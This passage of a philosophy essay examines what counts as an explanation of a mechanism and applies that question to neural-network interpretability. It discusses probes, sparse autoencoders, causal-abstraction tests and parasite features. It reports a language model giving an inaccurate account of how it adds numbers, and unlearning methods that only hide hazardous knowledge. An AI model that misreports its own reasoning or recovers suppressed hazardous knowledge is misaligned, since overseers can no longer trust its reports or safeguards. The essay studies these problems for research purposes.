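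The constraint differs from a demand for accuracy because it excludes some accurate models and admits some inaccurate ones. The rearranged pendulum formula gives the rod's length correctly, but the constraint excludes it as an explanation of that length. It also excludes a model that derives Carla's lung cancer from her yellow fingers, though that model may contain only truths. In a simpler case from Woodward, some cheese has disappeared and somebody says it is as if a mouse had eaten it. This could be true even if the cat ate the cheese, and it might lead us to expect crumbs on the floor, but it doesn't explain where the cheese went.

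Predictive success is not enough to satisfy the constraint either, as Ptolemy's astronomy shows. But the constraint does admit the Newtonian model of the tides and the model of a pendulum with a weightless rod, both of which a simple demand for accuracy would exclude.

Wright and Van Eck could answer that they always meant accuracy about what is *relevant*. Most philosophers would agree that a good explanation is accurate in the relevant respects. But the content of the constraint then depends entirely on what "relevant" means, and philosophers disagree about that. Hempel thought that a fact was relevant if it helped to make the phenomenon expectable, so his account allowed the length of a flagpole's shadow to explain the flagpole's height. Peña and Wright have a point about the name, since the constraint does require certain claims to be true, but it also specifies which claims, and this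 specification is not a platitude.

### Nobody sees the bare mechanism

A different worry is that the constraint is useless even if it is correct, because scientists never compare a model with the mechanism itself. They compare it with measurements, images and other models, all of which they have to interpret. In *Explanation, representation and information*, Karadimas makes a related objection to the ontic conception, that it deals with events scientists cannot observe. He holds that explanation mostly works by passing information from one representation to another.

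A model may meet a standard before anyone can tell that it does, as in Van Eck's argument about causal roles. But a standard that nobody could apply would be little help to scientists, so defenders of a standard need to say how evidence can show whether a model meets it.

Woodward's answer is that scientists eliminate rivals. They assume that the phenomenon has some explanation, list the possible ones, and look for evidence that rules out all but one. Suppose that children who sleep with a night light turn out to be short-sighted more often than other children. There are at least five possible explanations:

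- The light harms their eyes.
- Short-sighted children ask for a light.
- Short-sighted parents leave lights on and also pass on their short sight.
- The light does some harm, and the parents' short sight accounts for the rest.
- Two separate factors each lead both to night lights and to short sight.

Each of these, if true, would fully account for the correlation. Many philosophers would favor the simplest from the start because it would be the best explanation. Woodward disagrees, noting that no serious researcher would dismiss the parents' eyesight because a theory without it is simpler. Researchers could instead assign the lights to children at random. This breaks any link between the light and the parents' eyesight, so if the children with lights still become short-sighted more often, the light is doing some harm. If they don't, it probably isn't. Nobody observes the mechanism directly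 in this experiment, but the result depends on what light does to eyes, not on how anyone represents it.

One problem is that the true explanation may not be on the list. Woodward replies that scientists can sometimes search a whole space of possibilities. Physicists, for instance, describe a large family of rival theories of gravity by a few measurable numbers. Measuring one of these numbers precisely rules out every theory in the family that gives it a different value, including theories that nobody has worked out. Few fields can search so systematically, and in most of biology researchers have to rely on having looked hard for alternatives and found none.

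The access problem is less serious for the weaker constraint than for stronger ones. To apply the weaker constraint, scientists have to rule out only the rivals that differ about dependencies in a limited domain, not every rival account of what ultimately exists.

### Lungs and veins

The mechanistic part of the constraint refers to a system's parts, but people can divide a system in more than one way. Stuart Glennan remarked in 1992, in a passage that Wright and Van Eck quote, that veins and lungs are "both really parts of human bodies, even though they overlap". A physiologist who studies breathing will pick out the lungs, and one who studies circulation will pick out the vessels, some of which run through the lungs. Biologists can't determine the correct division from instruments alone. Franklin-Hall points out that an electron micrograph of a cell shows roughly how dense the material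 is in different places, and that the biologist has to decide where one component ends and the next begins. If the parts depend on our interests, perhaps the mechanism does too.

Interests affect which question a model answers, and therefore which parts appear in it, but not what happens when somebody changes the system. Both physiologists have to say that a clot blocking the artery to the lungs will lower the oxygen in the blood. If their models made different predictions about this, at least one would be wrong, however useful its way of dividing up the body. Two decompositions can therefore both be legitimate as long as they give the same result for every change that both can describe. We should give up talking about *the* mechanism of a body or a cell as if there were only one, but that is a small loss, since mechanists already say that a mechanism is always *for* some phenomenon.

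This does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem of what makes some parts better than others. Her quarter-neurons meet the constraint if we ask only whether cutting the axon would prevent the release of neurotransmitter. We can still call them a poor explanation if we adopt Woodward's view that one theory is more informative than another when it lets us correctly answer every what-if question that the other does, and some more. We can also use the textbook model to work out where cutting the axon would matter and what poisons that block sodium channels would do, so it is better than the quarter-neuron model.

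By the same measure, however, a model of every atom in the neuron is better than the textbook. A defender of the constraint can accept this and say that we prefer the textbook because we can use it, which is an epistemic reason. Or she can appeal again to Craver's demand for only the relevant factors. Either way, the weaker constraint does not by itself determine which level of description is best.

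### Pathways and efficient codes

If the constraint asks only for dependencies, many things that nobody would call mechanisms will satisfy it. Michael Silberstein, whose argument Hochstein discusses, thinks mechanists face this problem whenever they relax their requirements. He argues that much of what the brain does depends on features of whole networks, which scientists cannot understand by taking the brain apart and assigning a task to each piece. A mechanistic account that requires this kind of decomposition does not fit such cases, but without the requirement, he says, it becomes "too broad, non-unique or downright trivial".

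Lauren Ross finds a similar distinction in how biologists talk. When they describe a *pathway*, such as the route from a gene through its products to a trait, they trace what leads to what and deliberately leave out how each step works. To describe a *mechanism*, they break something into its parts to show how one thing causes another. Ross thinks these are different kinds of explanation, each good by its own standards.

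The weaker constraint can accommodate both kinds because it has two parts. The general part applies to any explanation that gives dependencies, including pathways and networks. The second part, which requires locating those dependencies among parts and activities, applies only to mechanistic explanations. A biologist meets the general requirement by saying that a trait disappears when a certain gene is missing, and meets the second by also saying what the gene's product does in the cell. The boundary is not sharp, since a description of a pathway usually includes some parts, but nothing important depends on exactly where we draw it. Hochstein suggests that mechanists and Ross are partly discussing different things, because mechanists are describing what systems are like and Ross is describing how scientists use a word.

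The general part of the constraint still rules some explanations out. Mazviita Chirimuuta describes explanations in neuroscience on which a circuit has a certain arrangement because that arrangement computes something efficiently. She does not think these explanations are mechanistic, and the constraint does not require them to be, but it does require that the efficiency made a difference. If evolution or learning favoured the circuit because it was efficient, then the arrangement depends on its efficiency. If the circuit took that form for some unrelated reason, a model that describes it as efficient is still accurate, but the efficiency does not explain why the circuit is arranged that way.

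### What the other views would still reject

Craver could accept most of the verdicts in the table and still object that the constraint leaves out the most important kind of explanation. On his view, a model is good because it describes an ontic explanation, so the word "explanation" applies primarily to the mechanism. Marie Kaiser and Marta Halina have defended similar views, on which descriptions explain only because they communicate information about the explanation in the world. Hochstein replies that we can say everything such philosophers care about without calling mechanisms explanations. He seems right about the standards for good models, but his reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that causes explained things before any models existed.

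A defender of the strict mapping requirement would say that the weaker constraint is too easy on models like Hodgkin and Huxley's, because it lets a modeller avoid a problematic variable by choosing a question that does not involve it. But a modeller who does this can no longer claim to have explained whatever that variable was meant to represent. Strevens would dispute the verdict on the tides. He thinks that a correct explanation contains only truths, so he would have to show that the oceanographers' answer does not really include a force.

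Philosophers on the epistemic side would object mainly to the name, since they consider any view on which explanations are accurate descriptions a version of their own. The constraint's defenders can concede this. Bokulich would add that we should also ask whether scientists have represented the phenomenon itself well. Karadimas would probably object to more than the name, because he criticizes the ontic conception for being unable to accommodate explanations from false propositions. The weaker constraint allows false propositions in a model, but not in the part that answers the question.

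## What explanations of neural networks claim to describe

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple calculations. In a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, the input numbers stand for text and the output numbers are probabilities for what comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's settings until its outputs are good enough, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Researchers are therefore in much the same position as physiologists studying a squid axon, except that they can see everything inside the network.

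### Weights, activations and features

The settings, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. The values that the network calculates for a particular input are its activations. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. For instance, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the values 8 and 3 gets a total of 4 − 3 = 1. If the first value drops to 2, the total is −2, and a common function turns all negative totals into zero. (Most recent language models use functions that allow negative activations.)

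A network's neurons form layers, and we can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a direction in this space that researchers interpret as a concept, such as "this text is in French". In a layer of only two neurons, the direction for French might be (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are (4, −3), its strength is zero, although both activations are nonzero.

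A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that together carry out a task. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as its language, from the network's activations.

### A mechanism in full view

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* pointed out in 2023 that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. They can read every weight, change any value in the middle of a calculation, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged, which no physiologist can do with an axon.

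Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every output therefore has at least one trivial explanation, a complete record of the calculation, which amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. The record does well by several of the standards philosophers have proposed. Like one of Hempel's arguments, it shows that the output was to be expected, and it satisfies the mapping requirement without exception. Franklin-Hall had to imagine a model that follows every atom in a neuron, but the equivalent for a neural network is a file on a computer. Yet someone who read through its billions of multiplications would not learn why, for example, the network answered in French.

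This is awkward for the strong ontic view. If the mechanism is the explanation, then once training ended, researchers already had the explanation of everything the network does, and it is unclear what they are still looking for. Craver could answer that they are looking for a good text about the mechanism, but then producing that text is all the work that remains. The complete record is not a good text because, like the list of atomic movements, it does not show which few numbers made the difference between French and English.

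### Four conditions

Researchers who try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computation call their field mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are model-level, which means that they concern the network alone. A chatbot is a larger system that may also search the web or choose among several outputs, so an account of the network may not explain what the chatbot does.
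- They are ontic, in that the things they mention are real. A pen did not fall off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, since there is no aether.
- They are causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. A law that all metals expand when heated doesn't do this for a hot rod, but an account of its atoms vibrating harder and moving apart does.
- They are falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss this condition, but the word normally means that some possible result would show the explanation to be wrong.

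In practice, they use "ontic" for a standard that representations have to meet, although they cite Salmon for the second condition and write that ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities", which sounds like the strong ontic view. In their example, the story about the pen is flawed because it mentions something that does not exist, and only a representation can mention things. Their standard is close to the view, which Bokulich rejects, that only accurate representations explain.

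This standard excludes some work on neural networks. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that a change sometimes seen during training occurs because the process favours more efficient circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. As with efficient circuits in the brain, the weaker constraint allows the explanation if efficiency made a difference to which circuit the network learned.

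### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer.

Suppose a network multiplies numbers by 6 by doubling them and then tripling the result. For an input of 4, it calculates 8 and then 24. If an explanation had the network tripling first, the steps would be 12 and then 24. That explanation gives the wrong intermediate values but the right output for every input, so no test of behaviour could expose the mistake.

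This distinction is useful, but the definition leaves two gaps. First, the complete record of the calculation is perfectly faithful, so researchers must want more than faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and also ask for explanations that are compact and illuminating. Second, an explanation that gets the causal wiring wrong may still give the right values on every ordinary input, like the model of neurons A and B that left out neuron C. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later add that the causal structure must match at each stage, and this requirement matters more than matching values.

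### Does a network contain its own explanation?

More broadly, they claim that a trained network already contains explanations, which researchers extract. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structures the "ur-explanation", from the German prefix meaning "original".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply the argument first to networks, which make accurate predictions about cases outside their training data, so what the networks have learned probably corresponds to something in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and still holds when she intervenes on them, it is probably close to the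 ur-explanation.

The first step makes it plausible that a successful network has learned *some* regularities, but they need not be the true ones. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well. A network could learn to predict the position of Mars with something like epicycles, and the right explanation of the network would then mention epicycles even though Mars does not move in them, so explaining a network is a separate task from using it to explain the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has a *unique* ur-explanation. Predictive success does not establish this, since several accounts of one network may predict equally well.

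Even if a network has structure, people may be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can understand everything important in such systems the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and do not argue for it. Networks might rely on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make intelligible to us. If so, Craver's remark that some phenomena have explanations nobody will ever know would apply even to networks whose every weight we can read.

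They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose a network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and a simplified version gives it 0.6. The simplified version is far off if we compare probabilities, but matches the network perfectly if we compare only the word each considers most likely.

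All this fits the weaker constraint better than the strong ontic view. The project requires facts about which internal values affect which others, and those facts must hold whether or not anyone has described them. The question being asked then sets the range and the tolerance. Calling those facts an explanation already in the network adds no testable claim.

### What the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate. Ontological faithfulness requires that an explanation describe what is really in the network. Instrumental adequacy requires only that it serve its purpose, such as prediction or control. Suppose researchers find a "deception feature" and can adjust it to make a model more or less deceptive. The feature is instrumentally adequate for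 controlling deception, but it may be a mixture of several things, none of which represents deception in the network.

They use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions to judge how much a result shows. The ladder starts with questions about which things occur together, then moves to what happens if we change something, and finally to what would have happened in a particular case. The table gives some of their examples, mostly about a model that refuses harmful requests.

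| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is available there | Whether the network uses it to refuse |
| A verbal label predicts when a feature is active | The label fits the feature's activity | Whether the feature does what the label suggests |
| Changing some activations changes how often the model refuses | Those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested | Whether other routes exist, and whether the effect carries over to new prompts |
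| On one prompt, a different activation would have led to refusal | The activation mattered on that occasion | What happens on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 papers. For about half of the claims, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes" may mean only that a probe can decode information from the network, or it may mean that the network relies on that information.

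They consider claims about particular cases the hardest to verify. This seems overstated for networks in one respect, because a researcher can run yesterday's prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened if yesterday's patient had taken a different drug. But the researcher may not know what she has altered in the model, for example whether it is only the model's estimate of how harmful the request is or several things at once.

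Joshi and colleagues ask for causal evidence but do not insist on a single true list of parts. They compare a network to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which seem identical until someone brings a magnet near. Researchers can establish only relations that hold up under the interactions available to them. This is close to Woodward's view that explanations need correct dependencies more than a correct ontology.

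### Readable but unused

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. For example, a network might estimate house prices from floor area and street number. One of its neurons copies the street number, but every weight leading out of that neuron is zero. A probe could recover the street number perfectly from this neuron, but changing the neuron's value would never change the estimated price. Real networks are less tidy, but much of the information in the input can survive in the activations because nothing removes it.

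*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a language model uses a property by removing it from the model's internal representations and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its task. In the simplest case, removing a property means deleting one direction. If a model's activations are (5, 0) and the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the feature is 3. We subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and get (3.2, −2.4), where the feature's strength is zero. If the model still predicts words as well as before, it was not relying on what we deleted.

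Elazar and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech and other properties in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. Even a nearly perfect probe is therefore a poor guide to what a network uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test for whether activations represent something, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry the information, the network must use it, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the input. Researchers can check the last condition by changing the activations so that the network treats an English sentence as French. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information.

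### Carrying the one

A plausible account can be false even when it comes from the model itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is in the nineties, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

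The school method correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it fails the weaker constraint as an account of what the network did, because it gets the dependencies wrong. Suppose someone altered only the last-digit path, so that it treated 59 as ending in 3. If the network were carrying, 6 + 3 would give 9 with nothing to carry, and the answer would be 89. With parallel paths, the rough estimate would still put the sum in the nineties, and the answer would be 99.

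Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer evidence that helps explain such cases. They found that a model can report only a limited set of its internal representations, while much more processing goes on outside that set. If the paths for addition lie outside it, the model's description of how it adds must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the many explanations of carrying in its training data.

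Researchers' own methods can also mislead them. In 2009 a team showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found that parts of its brain "responded" to the emotions shown. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, and even some causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has not learned anything, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong.

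### Neurons or features?

To explain a circuit, researchers have to identify its parts, and they disagree about what those are. Many neurons, the obvious candidates, respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

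Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Training them minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where **a** is the list of original activations, **â** is the reconstruction, each *f*ᵢ is the strength of one direction, and λ determines how much it costs to use many directions. The activations (3, 4) illustrate the trade-off. We can describe them as 3 units of one neuron and 4 of the other, at a cost of 7λ, or as 5 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8), at a cost of 5λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but training favours the single direction.

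That preference comes from the researchers, who assume that few features are active at a time. Whether the network also treats the direction as a unit depends on how later neurons weight the two values. A later neuron with incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.8 calculates the same 5, so the network uses the feature. If every later weight on the second neuron is zero, the network never combines the two values, and the feature exists only in the researchers' description.

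In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes an argument of this kind against the standard example of superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found that example in 2019, in an image model where a car feature appeared to be spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

Cammarata thinks neurons mostly start with one job and grow into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in one language model about 90 per cent of these have one main job and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and concedes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

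Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, ask what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

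This resembles how biologists identify a part's causal role. It also explains some of the disagreement, since a neuron can have many triggers but a single effect.

Researchers who favour neurons as the unit of description also have evidence about sparsity. According to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

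A small share of a very large network can still be a lot of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the increase in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each word or piece of a word grew about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants an explanation short enough to follow.

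Under the weaker constraint, neither neurons nor features are preferable in general, just as neither lungs nor blood vessels are. Neurons have the advantage of being present before anyone trains a second network to find them. A feature belongs in an explanation only if it affects what the network does, and a low reconstruction error does not show this.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about what is really in the network. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by performance on those tasks. The argument has force because the field's internal measures have been unreliable. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well,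 and its features can get convincing labels, even when they reveal little about what the network learned.

Others have moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test neurons as tools and find that they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

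Usefulness is a sensible standard for tools, because a classifier that reliably catches harmful text is worth having even if nobody knows how it works. But a useful classifier is not yet an explanation, and the people who use it will want to know when it will stop working. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it depends on something those situations share. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders that did well on their training data but failed on data of a different kind.

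Lindsey's new priorities also include finding out why models misbehaved in particular incidents. To prevent the next incident, an investigator needs the actual cause of the last one, not just an explanation that fits it.

Shone and Dunlap report a case in which the result of a practical test did not match the facts about the network. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and developers can check them by seeing whether the model now fails questions on the subject. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a method passes the check, but someone who finds a way around the hiding will get the knowledge back.

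## Testing whether an explanation fits a neural network

Two networks can give the same answer to every question but calculate it differently. To find out how a network works, researchers therefore have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this idea into a method. Researchers write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. They then check whether changing the part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

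### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose two networks both output *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃. The left-first network adds *x*₁ and *x*₂, stores the result as a hidden value, and then adds *x*₃. The right-first network stores *x*₂ + *x*₃ and then adds *x*₁. We run each network on (1, 2, 3), but replace its hidden value with the one it calculates for (4, 5, 7).

| | Left-first network | Right-first network |
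|---|---|---|
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Hidden value for (4, 5, 7) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) with that hidden value inserted | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

This replacement is an interchange intervention. No ordinary input could have separated the two explanations, but one swap does.

Not every swap would have worked. If we had taken the hidden value from (4, 5, 6), both networks would have output 12. The two explanations give the same prediction whenever *x*₁ and *x*₃ change by the same amount from one input to the other, and here both rise by 3. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy:

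IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)]

*D* is the set of input pairs they try. In each pair, *b* is the input whose run they alter and *s* is the input that supplies the inserted value. *N* is the network's output after the swap, *A* is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 if *N* and *A* are equal and 0 otherwise. If we draw all the numbers at random from 0 to 9, the false explanation that the right-first network adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ first still predicts about 6.7 per cent of swaps correctly.

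### When only some swaps succeed

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative algorithm predicted the result of every swap. The best of the partial sums was *x*₁ + *x*₂, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

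One algorithm scored perfectly at every layer, but it adds all three numbers in a single step, so we learn nothing from it about the order of the calculation. A high score is only weak evidence for an algorithm that makes no risky predictions.

A score of, say, 70 per cent is also hard to interpret. The explanation might be right about most inputs, or it might be wrong about how the network works and still often predict the right number. Pîslar and colleagues suggest assigning different algorithms to different inputs and leaving the rest to the uninformative algorithm. They call the share of inputs with an informative algorithm the *strength* of the explanation. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, when every swap had to succeed, some algorithms covered half the inputs or fewer, while certain combinations covered 75 or 88 per cent. When a fifth of the swaps were allowed to fail, every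 algorithm covered all the inputs.

This makes the range and tolerance of the weaker constraint explicit. But sorting inputs by where an algorithm succeeds also makes success easier. The researchers would need an independent reason to think the network treats those groups of inputs differently.

### Maps that fit anything

A network may store a value as a direction across many neurons, so researchers often can't swap one neuron at a time. Instead they use an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, they train the map so that as many swaps as possible give the result the algorithm predicts.

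The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, *any* algorithm for a task is an abstraction of *any* network that performs it. Their proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- no layer loses information, so its activations identify the input exactly;
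- in every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activations identify the input. This lets us build a map that looks up both inputs, finds the output the algorithm would give after the swap, and returns activations that produce it. The map itself contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

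Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible, non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors match, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on an untrained network.

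With linear maps, the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, although Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify that impression formally. They also found that a map trained on some names failed on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map trained on some cases will work on others.

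### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that restricting researchers to linear maps does not solve the problem either. Its thought experiment concerns a network that correctly writes "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter".

Suppose one layer contains two values, *g* and *n*. The value *g* is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but nothing later in the network uses it. The value *n* determines the verb, which is "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. A sentence about a man gives (−1, −0.4), and one about a woman gives (1, −0.4). We rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take the new coordinate that mixes *g* and *n* equally, and replace its value in the man's run with its value from the woman's run. This raises both *g* and *n* by 1, giving (0, 0.6), and the verb changes from "is"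 to "are". Someone who saw only this swap might wrongly conclude that the network uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for gender and verbs in a Pythia model, and a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model that added two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy.

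The proposed algorithm was the school method of carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 does not. If the model carries, then inserting the carry value from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed those dimensions for addition. This suggests that the carrying explanation could pass the swap test without describing how the model adds. The evidence is strong but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

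Not everyone thinks such features make an explanation worthless. In an earlier dispute about a similar illusion, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found in this way can still help people predict and control a network. But an explanation can be useful in this way without showing what the network does when nobody intervenes.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of six neurons

Several explanations can pass the tests even without alignment maps that mix neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit in it.

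Researchers first searched a network for circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, 535.8 interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. XOR can be calculated in several ways. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. They listed 56 such formulas and tried two of them on this network. Both passed every swap, under a combined total of 159 different assignments to neurons.

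Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

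XOR has only four inputs, so it offers unusually few swaps that could separate one explanation from another. Part of the problem may therefore come from the task rather than the method. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Rivals, equivalents and levels

On the strong ontic view, this network has one explanation, the network itself, and the 45,500 accounts are descriptions of it. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the accounts. The results also count against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network contains a unique "ur-explanation", or at least against the hope of finding it with current tests. On the epistemic view, many of the accounts may be explanations, and people can choose whichever suits their purpose. But, as with the lungs and the veins,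 accounts that predict different results for the same change cannot all be right.

Under the weaker constraint, we should compare accounts by what they imply about changes to the network. Two accounts are equivalent if they imply the same result for every change that either describes, as when one describes a hidden value as *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the other as half of 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. They describe different levels if one only adds detail to the other, as "it adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ first" does to "it adds three numbers". They are rivals if they imply different results for some change, as the left-first and right-first explanations do.

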